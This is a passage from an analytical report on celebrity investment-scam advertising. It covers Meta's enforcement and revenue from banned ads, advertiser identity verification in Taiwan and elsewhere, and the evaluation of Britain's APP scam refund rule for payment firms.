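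The revenue limit supports the same conclusion. Meta took in about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, so the limit of 0.15% came to about $135 million. Uren compares this with the $16 billion a year from scams and banned goods; it is about 1.7% of half that sum. According to the documents, scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", such as those that impersonate a public figure or a brand, brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team had used the whole limit on those advertisements, it could have removed only about 4% of them by value. In practice it had less room, because honest advertisements blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit.

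### The China team

Tougher enforcement reduced banned advertising from China on Meta's platforms. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad, and in 2024 they spent more than $18 billion doing so. Meta calculated that about 19% of that money came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up an anti-fraud team for China that used tougher enforcement tools, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024. At 2024 spending levels, that drop equals about $1.8 billion a year in revenue for Meta.

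According to a late-2024 document, Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By the middle of 2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone told Reuters that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure, and that his instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere.

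The share fell while the team was working and rose after it stopped, which is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, where something else may have changed at the same time. The new agencies probably contributed to the rise too, so nobody can say how much of it came from closing the team. The figures also mix scams with gambling and pornography, and they don't measure victims' losses. Even so, they show that Meta could have had far fewer banned advertisements from China.

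Part of the problem was that Meta protected its partners. It sells most Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, which supply smaller ones. When the software flagged an advertisement from one of the large agencies, Meta left it running until a person had checked it, which might take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

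In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had spent $28 million in a month on advertisements that broke the company's rules. More than three-quarters of that spending came from protected accounts. The staff proposed closing accounts that had spent only $2.8 million of this, and first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of growth would not object. Stone said those figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

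Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Facebook, suggested a simpler remedy to Fortune. He would measure how often each agency's advertisements break the rules and drop the worst agencies (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*). Agencies would then have a reason to check their own customers.

### A reporter's test

The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested the agency route in November 2025. Using his real name, he told three agencies that he wanted to run cryptocurrency advertisements that broke Meta's rules. All three accepted him, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less plus a commission. In his advertisements, he showed money raining on a man at a computer and asked whether viewers wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year.

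Meta began to approve the advertisements within 20 minutes. More than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw them in a week, and over three dozen got in touch. Horwitz told those people that he was a journalist and that the returns were too good to be true. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's software had shut flagged advertisements down immediately. So the software could sometimes recognise this kind of scam, but advertisements placed through the agency accounts got past it. After Reuters showed Meta its findings, the company deleted its public directory of partners and said it was reviewing the programme.

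Meta also deployed AI here by offering Horwitz Advantage+, a tool that writes and illustrates advertisements. The tool used his material to produce ten new versions with AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system", a claim he had not made. Meta suggested running all of them and moving his money to whichever performed best, but he declined.

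The test used no celebrity, so it shows nothing about face matching, and a few hundred dollars' worth of advertisements is a small sample. It does show that a fraudster can use a platform's own tools, without any outside generator, to make more versions of an advertisement and more persuasive ones. Sharma says Google designs its own advertising tools to follow its policies and tests them against abuse. Running the same experiment on Google would be a cheap way to check that claim.

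### New targets and outside counts in 2026

Meta planned internally to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. It has published no figure showing whether it is on course. Its public target, set out in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), is for advertisers whose identity it has verified to bring in 90% of advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% in March.

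According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Users reported the other nearly 13 million first. People may also have seen some of the 92%, since most people who see a scam probably scroll past without reporting it.

Google publishes a more useful number in its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, which counts 8.3 billion advertisements blocked or removed for all kinds of violation, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. As many as 83 million may therefore have been seen before they were removed. Google linked 602 million of the 8.3 billion to scams and suspended four million accounts for scam-related activity. It also says it made 80% fewer wrongful suspensions than the year before, but doesn't give the number. Neither company's total includes the scams it never caught.

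Most outside counts of scam advertisements depend on Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements. Reuters found that in 2024 Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for there, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams they found. According to an internal document, the aim was to make bad advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this was not misleading, because deleting the scams from the library also removed them from Meta's platforms. The deletions protected some users, but they also left fewer scams in the results of common searches than in the rest of the library, so researchers who search it by celebrity name will probably undercount scams.

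The Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, identified 63 scam advertisers that had run more than 150,000 political advertisements and spent $49 million, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025). Many used deepfakes of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and others to offer government benefits that don't exist. The group looked only among the biggest spenders in the political category, according to its *Broken Promises*, so it would have missed small operators and ordinary investment scams.

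A count published by the Social Science Research Council found 350,549 advertisements for health products on Facebook and 2,073 on Google between 2023 and 2026. Some of the Facebook advertisements impersonated doctors and celebrities. The gap is too large to explain entirely by differences between the two companies' databases, and it fits with an internal Meta review from April 2025 that concluded scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google.

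Outsiders are also finding scams that Meta missed. Meta took down 26,255 Facebook pages reported by Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group with official status under EU law as a reporter of illegal content. Debunk.org estimates that these pages had run about 5.9 million advertisements, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). That equals almost 4% of Meta's worldwide removals for the year, though some of the pages involved illegal gambling. In Singapore, police information helped Meta act against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked accounts, pages and other items in 2026, the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced in September.

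A Singaporean code announced in August requires Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to stop suspected scam advertisements before publication and to check for links that hide their real destination (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code*). The platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply.

On 3 December the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had generated billions of views in the EU. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the company for not properly assessing AI-made impersonations of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to identify who is behind its advertisements, let users report many at once, and exchange warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejects the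 finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

Removing scam advertisements faster would have limited effect while the same buyers can return. The Austrian regulator KommAustria found in its *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* that Meta had already removed 62.4% of the scam advertisements studied by the time the researchers collected their data. Most had lasted only days or hours, but new ones kept appearing.

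The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found the same pattern among advertisers offering fake benefits to older Americans, often using deepfaked celebrities. Meta had removed an average of 151 advertisements per scam advertiser, but these advertisers were still buying new ones, according to All About Cookies' *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads*. One account, Golden Help For All, kept advertising while it accumulated 1,335 violations.

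## Does checking who buys the advertisement work better?

Banned advertisers keep returning to Facebook and Instagram because opening a new account takes almost no effort. For most advertisements, Meta requires only a user account, which anyone can open with an email address or phone number and an unchecked name and date of birth. Advertiser verification requires buyers to prove who they are before they can advertise, so a ban applies to the person or company as well as the account.

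### How the check works

Taiwan has some of the most detailed rules. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains them. The platform judges the risk posed by whoever publishes the advertisement and whoever pays for it, then confirms their identities by a method that suits the risk, such as a digital signature, a one-time code or a match with a bank account. The advertisement must show the public who published it and who paid, although one name is enough if both parties have passed the check and pose little risk. When the police or a ministry reports a suspected fraud, the platform has 24 hours to remove the advertisement. It must also suspend the publisher's account and give the police the identity details it holds.

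For financial advertisements, a platform also needs evidence that a financial regulator has authorised the firm, because proof of identity does not show whether a seller is allowed to sell bonds. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Google has required this evidence in Taiwan since 2022, and the messaging app LINE accepts investment advertisements only from institutions that the financial regulator has approved. A platform that ran this check properly would have asked the sellers of Karen's bonds for a licence that they almost certainly did not have.

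None of these steps involves examining the video, which matters because many fake endorsements contain no synthetic media. KommAustria found that fraudsters on Meta's platforms systematically impersonate well-known people but use deepfakes only in some cases. Like the signed-endorsement scheme, a check on the buyer works against any kind of fake and adds no difficulty for an honest advertiser who has licensed a digital copy of a celebrity. However, it cannot show whether the celebrity agreed to appear. A verified buyer can still publish a fake Starmer endorsement, but the police then have a name to investigate and the platform can refuse that buyer in future.

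### Middlemen and rented accounts

Checking the account holder achieves little if they are only a middleman. The large Chinese agencies that sell Meta's advertising let smaller agencies use their accounts, and Meta often has no direct contact with the smaller agencies' clients. According to the Reuters articles on the Pulitzer Prizes website, the new Chinese agencies that Meta verified in 2024 brought in advertising worth $240 million a year, and Meta found that half of it broke its safety rules. Meta stopped verifying new Chinese agencies later that year.

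Identity documents can be false too. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread and that fraudsters used AI tools to produce documents in case Meta asked for them. One of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, Beijing Tengze Technology, gave a headquarters address that did not exist. More than half of its advertisements had broken Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

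Taiwan's law partly deals with middlemen by covering both the payer and the publisher of an advertisement, including when it arrives through an advertising network. Horwitz's test suggests that such rules can restrict rented accounts. Meta's system would not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification, even though he was using the agencies' accounts.

### Taiwan's law

After a sharp rise in investment scam advertisements, Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. They gave Meta more time when it asked, but its progress still did not satisfy them. A 2024 law extended verification to all advertisers. That September the government named Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok as the platforms large enough for the new law to cover. The duties to verify buyers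 and display their names took effect on 1 January 2025.

According to Meta's staff, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

Meta's own figures show why the threat of fines was credible. The company estimated that advertisements breaking its rules made up about 18% of its Taiwanese advertising, or $342 million a year, which implies total sales there of about $1.9 billion. About 10,600 fines would have equalled a year's sales. At the 2024 peak, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' scans found more than seven times that many high-risk investment advertisements in a single week.

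In practice, Taiwan has fined Meta far less, about $590,000 in total for four violations in 2025. The first fine, in May, was for two advertisements that did not show who had placed and paid for them. TVBS News' *Meta fined NT$2.5 million for ad removal delay* (2025) describes another in August for missing the 24-hour deadline. Meta complied before it was fined, so the size of the possible fines probably mattered more than the amount it eventually paid.

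### A fall of 96% or 29%

In late 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that the stricter rules had reduced investment scam advertisements by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%. According to the ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026), its scans detected 77,484 high-risk financial and investment advertisements a week at the 2024 peak and about 388 a week in June 2026. Impersonation advertisements fell from a peak of 38,139 a week to about 670.

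Meta's internal tests found a much smaller effect. Verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in markets that required it. If verification had reduced Taiwan's investment advertisements by 29%, they would have fallen from their peak only to about 55,000 a week, and other causes would have had to remove more than 99% of those.

Part of the gap arises because the ministry measures from the worst week of 2024, so an ordinary decline after a peak counts as success. The decline may also have begun before verification became compulsory. Meta promised in July 2024 to prioritise removing high-risk accounts and advertisements, according to an earlier Ministry of Digital Affairs announcement. The ministry opened a public reporting site, Fraudbuster Web, on 30 September, three months before all advertisers had to be verified.

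These other measures were large. By mid-July 2026 the site had received 1.1 million reports, and officials had confirmed 542,082 of them as fraudulent. On average, the ministry asks platforms to remove more than 20,000 items a month. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs said that platforms also use the fraud patterns it reports to create training data and detection rules. It also said that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024. The stock exchange and industry groups ran separate searches, according to Taiwan News.

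The two results also differ in scope, since the ministry counts investment and impersonation advertisements that its own scans detect, while Meta's figure covers scam advertisements in general. Fraudsters who change their wording or switch products may drop out of the ministry's count but continue running scams. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) gives some sign of this, reporting a 733% surge in "one-page shopping scams" in the first half of 2026.

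Another official count rose after verification became compulsory. Taiwan's financial regulator collected 23,330 suspected scam advertisements from Meta and Google in the first five months of 2025, 7.1% more than a year earlier, according to a financial news site (陳, 2025). More active searching could explain the increase, but a count this high is hard to reconcile with these advertisements having almost disappeared by then. The steepest falls the ministry reported may have come later.

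Meta's 29% is an immediate effect, so it leaves out benefits that build up over time, such as banned buyers being unable to find another identity. It is also the largest result Meta found. Still, it probably comes closer than the ministry's figures to the effect of the identity check alone, and Meta produced it for internal use rather than to persuade a regulator. The ministry's figures show what identity checks, rapid removal, public reporting and the threat of very large fines can achieve together against advertisements the ministry already knows how to find.

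### Did victims lose less?

Taiwan also publishes losses, which matter more than advertisement counts. The police began publishing monthly figures in August 2024. The Taiwan Stock Exchange reports how much was lost to fake investment scams in the first month and says this was more than 64% of all fraud losses, which puts the total at about NT$13.9 billion. The later figures come from the Taipei Times (2025), another Taiwan Stock Exchange document and Washinmura's *MOI* (2026), which summarizes an interior ministry announcement. The number of cases comes from a separate Taipei Times article.

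| Measure | August 2024 | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to fake investment scams | NT$8.91 billion | NT$2.48 billion (October 2025) | −72% |
| Losses to all fraud | about NT$13.9 billion | NT$5.99 billion (November 2025) | −57% |
| Losses to all fraud | about NT$13.9 billion | NT$4.93 billion (April 2026) | −65% |
| Investment scam cases a day | more than 175 | 86.7 (July 2025) | about −50% |

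These big improvements make it unlikely that the fall in advertisements was only a result of how the ministry counts them. But the series starts in the middle of the reforms, so it cannot show the trend in losses before the reforms began.

If checks on investment advertisers caused the fall in fraud losses, investment losses should have fallen more than other fraud losses. Between August 2024 and October 2025, losses to fake investments fell 72%, while other fraud losses fell about 30%. However, the October figures list another NT$1.15 billion under dating scams that lead to fake investments. If the August figure for investment scams included such cases, the fall becomes 59% for investment scams and about 53% for everything else, so most of the difference disappears.

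Some fraud may also have moved to methods that need no advertisement. People posing as police officers or prosecutors took NT$6.2 billion in 3,114 cases between January and July 2025, an average of almost NT$2 million per case, according to Focus Taiwan's *CIB warns public to stay alert to fake AI police, prosecutor fraud* (2025).

Singapore's losses to all scams fell by about 18% in 2025, to S$913.1 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026), although the median loss per case rose. Hong Kong has a voluntary charter and does not require verification. Its fraud losses fell by only 1% in the first half of 2026, according to TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026), and investment fraud accounted for about half of them. The comparison slightly favours verification, but the three governments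 differ in many other ways, including how they police phone calls and bank transfers.

None of them publishes figures for losses to scams that began with an advertisement, let alone one with a fake celebrity. It is also unclear from the reports of Meta's tests whether anyone measured victims' losses. So there is fairly good evidence that verification reduces scam advertisements where it applies, but only circumstantial evidence that it saves victims money.

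### Where the blocked advertisements went

In Meta's tests, some of the harm moved to other countries. Advertisers can choose several countries for one campaign. When Taiwan's rule stopped an unverified advertiser there, Meta's software showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. A March 2025 document described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted" and noted that the harm would move too.

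Suppose a gang splits £21,000, the monthly cost of the fake Starmer advertisements, equally between Taiwan, Britain and Germany, spending £7,000 in each. If the gang cannot advertise in Taiwan and the software spends the whole budget in the other two countries, spending in Britain and Germany rises by 50%, to £10,500 each. People in Taiwan are safer, but the gang may reach almost as many people as before.

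Displacement is probably less complete in practice. As scammers spend more on advertisements in one country, they eventually reach people who are less likely to respond. Celebrity fakes are also harder to reuse abroad than other scams, since few people in Britain would recognise a Taiwanese broadcaster. A gang would need a new fake with a local face and language, though AI has made both cheaper. Reuters gives no figure for the share of harm that moved.

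National rules are still worthwhile for the countries that adopt them, but adding up their results would overstate the worldwide benefit. They also put pressure on other countries to act. In briefing notes for Zuckerberg, Meta staff warned that if enforcement in one country made fraud worse in others, regulators in those countries would probably crack down too. They concluded that unless verification was "enforced globally", Meta would mostly be moving scams elsewhere.

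A worldwide rule for Meta alone would leave other platforms open to scam advertisers. Newsroom America's *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) reports an American campaign group's complaint that platforms have no common verification process, so a scam advertiser can move from one to the next.

### Britain and Australia

In 2022 Meta promised to accept financial advertisements in Britain only from firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but it faces no fine for breaking that promise. According to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain*, in one week of November 2025 the FCA found 1,052 advertisements from unauthorised advertisers for currency trading and contracts for difference, which are high-risk bets on price movements. Advertisers the FCA had already reported to Meta placed 56% of them.

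Those repeat offenders are the most damaging part of the finding, because Meta could have stopped them without detecting anything new. Meta replied that it acts on the vast majority of reports within days. A second check in December again found that a few repeat offenders had placed most of the illegal advertisements.

A Reuters reporter then tried to run the same suspicious advertisement, which promised returns of 10% a week, in Britain and Australia. Australia has mandatory verification for financial advertisers, and Meta can be fined up to A$50 million there if it fails to detect scams. In both countries Meta asked the buyer to tick a box if the advertisement was for financial services, and the reporter left it blank. Meta approved the advertisement in Britain, but in Australia it recognised the advertisement as financial anyway, blocked it and asked for proof of authorisation.

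One advertisement in each country is a tiny sample, but the result shows the weak point of any authorisation check. The platform has to identify financial advertisements itself, because fraudsters will not declare theirs. Meta evidently can do this in Australia, and it attributed the result to improvements in its process there without explaining them. Martin Lewis concluded that the problem is about money, telling Reuters that technology companies would stop the scammers if it were worth their while.

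### What it would cost Meta

Verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost Meta about $2 billion, according to its documents. Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified. That is about $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, not counting any revenue it would recover from other advertisers. Staff thought the company could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks.

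The $7.9 billion is about half of the $16 billion that Meta projected from scams and banned goods in 2024. So even if every dollar lost came from banned advertising, about half of that advertising would remain, because its buyers could pass the check. Both estimates are rough, but they fit the finding that verification removes a substantial minority of scams.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "higher-impact tools". The verified Chinese agencies show that the first point is right, and a simple calculation supports the second. Suppose a usable false identity costs a gang £100. If Meta bans the account after it has reached 10,000 people, the identity adds 1 penny per person to the 2.4 pence that the fake Starmer advertisements cost. If the account reaches a million people first, the identity adds only a hundredth of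 a penny. Verification therefore needs quick detection, which includes banning advertisers at a lower threshold than a 95% estimated chance of fraud.

But quick detection also achieves little if a banned advertiser can easily return. Meta staff wrote in a November 2024 document that identity checks were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". Meta planned to announce voluntary verification of all advertisers in the first half of 2025, but postponed and then cancelled the announcement. According to the documents, its policy was to accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it.

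Cost does not seem to have stopped Google, which announced universal verification in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. A company that does checks for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser. Meta officials thought this too expensive, though Stone says Meta rejected the company because its process took too long. Google's verification may be one reason scams are harder to advertise there than on Meta, but the two companies also sell different kinds of advertising and use different detection systems.

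### New rules in 2026

More governments are making verification compulsory. Thailand has required platforms to check paying advertisers before publishing their ads since 1 November 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Mandates Advertiser Identity Verification for Social Media Platforms* (2026). Each check is valid for a year (Baker McKenzie, *Thailand upcoming social media advertisers verification requirements*, 2026). The rule also covers advertisers abroad who target people in Thailand, and The Nation Thailand reports that they can use a passport or foreign company documents. Malaysia planned a similar duty under a code due to take effect on 1 June, according to The Vibes' *Identity verification required for social media advertisers under new online safety regime* (2026).

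Meta introduced verification for financial advertisements in Poland after a request for a €250 million fine, according to iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026). The European Commission named advertiser verification as a possible remedy in its preliminary finding of 3 December, and Meta responded by pointing to the verification it already does, according to Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The United States is further behind. In September the FTC asked for views on a possible rule against impersonation in online advertisements, according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). It is too early for results from any of these measures.

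Meta has voluntarily set a target for verified advertisers to account for 90% of its revenue by the end of 2026. It had verified half of its advertisers by November, according to Sezen Yeşil, its policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, in Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). That half can account for more than half of revenue because a few large companies spend much of the money.

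Gangs that use many small accounts could still escape the check. On 2024 revenue, the remaining 10% would be more than $16 billion, about as much as Meta projected it would earn from ads for all scams and banned goods that year. Meta says this part will come from low-risk businesses such as "your local ice cream shop". Fraudsters with new accounts will try to look like these businesses, and Meta has reason to be suspicious of newcomers. A 2022 analysis in the documents that Reuters saw estimated that 70% of new advertisers were pushing scams, banned goods or shoddy products.

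## Do payment firms reduce the losses?

Scammers earn nothing until the victim sends money. Payment firms see that transfer whichever tool made the fake and whichever platform showed it, and they can prevent most of the loss even if they miss the first payment. In the average investment scam in UK Finance's data, about 98% of the loss comes after the usual first payment of about £250.

### What a bank can do at each stage

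| Control | Stage of the scam | How it works | Weak point in celebrity investment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Every payment | Software compares the amount, payee and device with the customer's habits | A first payment of £250 looks like ordinary spending |
| Name check | Adding a new payee | The bank tells the customer whether the name fits the account | The victim's own exchange account passes |
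| Warning | Just before a risky payment | A screen describes the likely scam | The caller can explain it away |
| Hold | Larger payments | The bank delays the money while it investigates | The victim may insist on paying |
| Conversation | Larger payments | Trained staff question the customer | It can take hours, and some victims still believe the caller |
| Crypto limits | Topping up an exchange account | The bank blocks or restricts transfers | Honest investors lose out too |
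| Mule detection | Money arriving and moving on | The receiving firm screens new customers and freezes suspicious accounts | A victim who sends coins needs no mule |

Scoring decides where most of the other controls apply, and it is difficult because scams are so rare. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, found about 90 scam payments in every million sent over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant bank transfers, in the year from October 2024. If a bank's software flagged half of these scams and 1% of honest payments, it would flag 45 scams and about 10,000 honest payments in every million, so only about one alert in 220 would be a scam. If it flagged only 0.1% of honest payments, about one alert in 23 would be. A bank can't phone that many innocent customers, so it calls only about payments that already look odd,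 such as a large transfer to a crypto exchange from someone who has never bought any crypto.

Firms told Frontier Economics that their controls had improved. One large firm spent £3.6 million on a larger and more senior fraud team, and by 2025 it detected 53% of the value of attempted scams before the payment went through. Another increased its weekly alerts by 207% during 2025, and the value of fraud it prevented rose by 193%. The value prevented per alert therefore fell by only about 5%, which suggests that additional alerts would have been worthwhile.

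These are the firms' own accounts, without comparison groups. If gangs attempted more fraud in 2025, a firm would have stopped more without getting better at it. Some controls also work only against particular scams. One bank added a notice to its app showing whether a call was really from the bank, and reports of fraudsters posing as the bank fell by more than 70%. The notice would not have helped Karen, whose callers said they were bond traders.

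Staff describe the aim of a phone call as "breaking the spell". This can take several conversations, sometimes lasting hours, and some customers still refuse to believe they are dealing with fraudsters. A warning screen costs far less but is easier to ignore. Halifax warned Karen, but she paid anyway while the fraudster was on the phone with her. Warnings worked better in the Ontario trial, but its participants had no fraudster coaching them.

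Some firms already test different warning designs by type of scam and size of payment. They could also compare a warning, a day's delay and a phone call by randomly assigning customers with similarly risky payments to one of the three and counting the losses they report over the next two years. Since 30 October 2024, the law has given British firms more time to hold a payment when they suspect fraud, but only eight of the firms that described their controls to Frontier Economics mentioned new holds or pauses on outgoing payments.

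The firm receiving a transfer can look for mule accounts. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) shows that, before the refund rule began, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 34% of the stolen money but only 19% of consumers' payments by value. At Prepay Technologies, £3,132 of every £1 million that customers received came from scams.

Catching a mule after the money arrives recovers relatively little. Since October 2024, receiving firms have returned 16% of the value of claims, and some money in 28% of cases. Large banks that had signed an earlier voluntary refund code recovered 19% of the value, compared with 5% to 6% for small firms. The large banks may notice the fraud sooner or try harder to recover the money.

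### The refund rule

The voluntary code began in 2019 and by 2022 covered about 90% of the relevant payments. In 2023, signatories refunded 68% of what their customers lost to APP scams. Other firms refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The firm that received the money usually paid nothing.

The reimbursement requirement replaced this arrangement on 7 October 2024. The victim's firm must normally refund an eligible claim within five business days, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. The victim's firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves from the scam. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities.

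The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full. It matters most in the largest investment frauds. Someone who lost £250,000, as the victim in Northern Ireland did, could claim only about a third of it.

The rule changed some firms' incentives much more than others'. On a £10,000 scam payment between two British firms, a sending firm that had signed the code would have borne about £6,800 of the loss on average and a non-signatory about £1,700, while the receiving firm would usually have borne nothing. Now each side can owe up to £5,000. Every firm gained a reason to look for mule accounts, and non-signatories gained a reason to watch outgoing payments. A bank that already refunded generously has, if anything,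 slightly less to lose on an outgoing payment than before.

Firms' behaviour mostly fits these incentives. Signatories tended to describe refinements to existing controls, while other firms more often described new spending. At one non-signatory, the chief executive led a review that produced new detection models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" and said its losses were about 50% below forecast.

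### What happened to losses

Frontier Economics obtained data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, interviewed 25 firms and other organisations, and received 15 responses to a voluntary survey. The rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no untreated group for comparison, so Frontier compared losses before and after. It also used contribution analysis, which meant setting out how the rule was expected to change firms' incentives and lead to better controls and fewer scams, then checking each step against the evidence and other explanations.

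They dated each scam by when the victim paid, not when the victim complained. To treat early and late months alike, they counted only losses that victims reported within six months of paying, which captured 80% of the 2023 total. They then fitted this model to 30 months of data, from April 2023 to September 2025:

monthly losses = α + β₁ × (January to September 2024) + β₂ × (October 2024 onwards) + separate effects for June, July, August and September + error

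Here α is the average monthly loss in 2023, after allowing for the summer peak in scams. The first period after 2023 is a transition, because firms knew the final rules from December 2023 and could prepare. β₂ is the difference between monthly losses under the rule and those in 2023. It was −£6.1 million a month, a fall of 21%, which gives the headline figure of £73 million a year.

The estimate is fairly steady under other assumptions. Starting the transition three months later lowers it to £5.5 million a month, and dropping the summer adjustment raises it to £7.7 million, so the plausible range is about £66 million to £92 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent over Faster Payments, so a drop in bank transfers doesn't explain the result.

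The number of scam payments fell less convincingly, from an average of 39,600 a month in 2023 to 34,700 under the rule, but by June 2025 it had reached 44,600, above the 2023 peak. The increase came mainly from purchase scams and, to a lesser extent, from advance fee scams, in which the victim pays upfront for money or a job that does not exist. Some firms also said fraudsters had begun splitting large payments into several small ones to avoid setting off alarms.

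### How much of the fall came from the rule?

The best evidence that the rule mattered is that the firms that stood to pay the most under it improved the most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud in 2023 cut those rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the biggest cut was 23% and some made none. For outgoing payments, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while results at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

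Part of this pattern could have other causes. A firm that has an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year whatever it does. Regulators were also putting direct pressure on the worst firms. The FCA stopped Guavapay, a small firm where nearly 11% of incoming transactions were fraudulent, from taking on new customers. But incoming fraud rates at the worst firms were 25 to 40 times those at the best, and bad luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size.

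The model also doesn't account for an existing decline in losses. Losses at the 14 largest banking groups were 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, even though no firm yet had to pay under the new rule. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, but scams may also have been declining for other reasons, and if so the model overstates the rule's effect.

The comparison could also understate the rule's effect, because it assumes that losses would have stayed at their 2023 level without the rule. Frontier Economics thinks they would probably have grown as people made more payments online and fraudsters used more AI, though nobody has measured by how much. UK Finance also blames AI for part of the recent growth in scams, including its use to mimic celebrities, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026).

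Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was a key driver of the fall and caused at least part of it. In its announcement, the Payment Systems Regulator described the whole £73 million as "due to the policy", which the evaluation does not establish.

### Costs and benefits

Frontier Economics estimated from 17 firms' responses that the rule also cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Of this, £31 million to £42 million went on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on claims, disputes and reporting. The estimate may be too high, because firms struggled to separate these costs from spending they would have made anyway.

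| £ million a year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in losses reported within six months | 73 | 73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −56 | −44 |
| **Net benefit** | **17** | **29** |
| Assumed fall in losses not yet reported | +18 | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4** | **8** |

The table omits refunds because they move losses from victims to firms without reducing them. Firms refunded a larger share of a smaller amount, so their total refund bill did not change and victims gained the full £73 million. Of this, £39 million came from higher refund rates and £34 million from scams that no longer happened and that firms would not have refunded before.

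The last two adjustments are guesses, and the result depends on them. If the rule caused only half the rise in international scams, the net benefit would be about £16 million to £28 million. Even the worst case in the table would show a net benefit if, without the rule, losses had grown by a little over 1% of their present level of roughly £350 million a year. The rule probably paid for itself in its first year, but not by much. The calculation also leaves out the distress that about 35,000 fewer scams a year would have spared people.

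The assumed £18 million is more doubtful than Frontier Economics suggests. This money comes from scams that victims take a long time to notice, mostly investment and romance frauds, and Frontier Economics assumes that these fell as much as other scams. It reasons that payment firms have at least as much incentive to stop large scams because the refunds are bigger. But when the victim of an investment scam pays through a crypto exchange, the payment firm owes no refund under the rule.

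### Why the official totals went up

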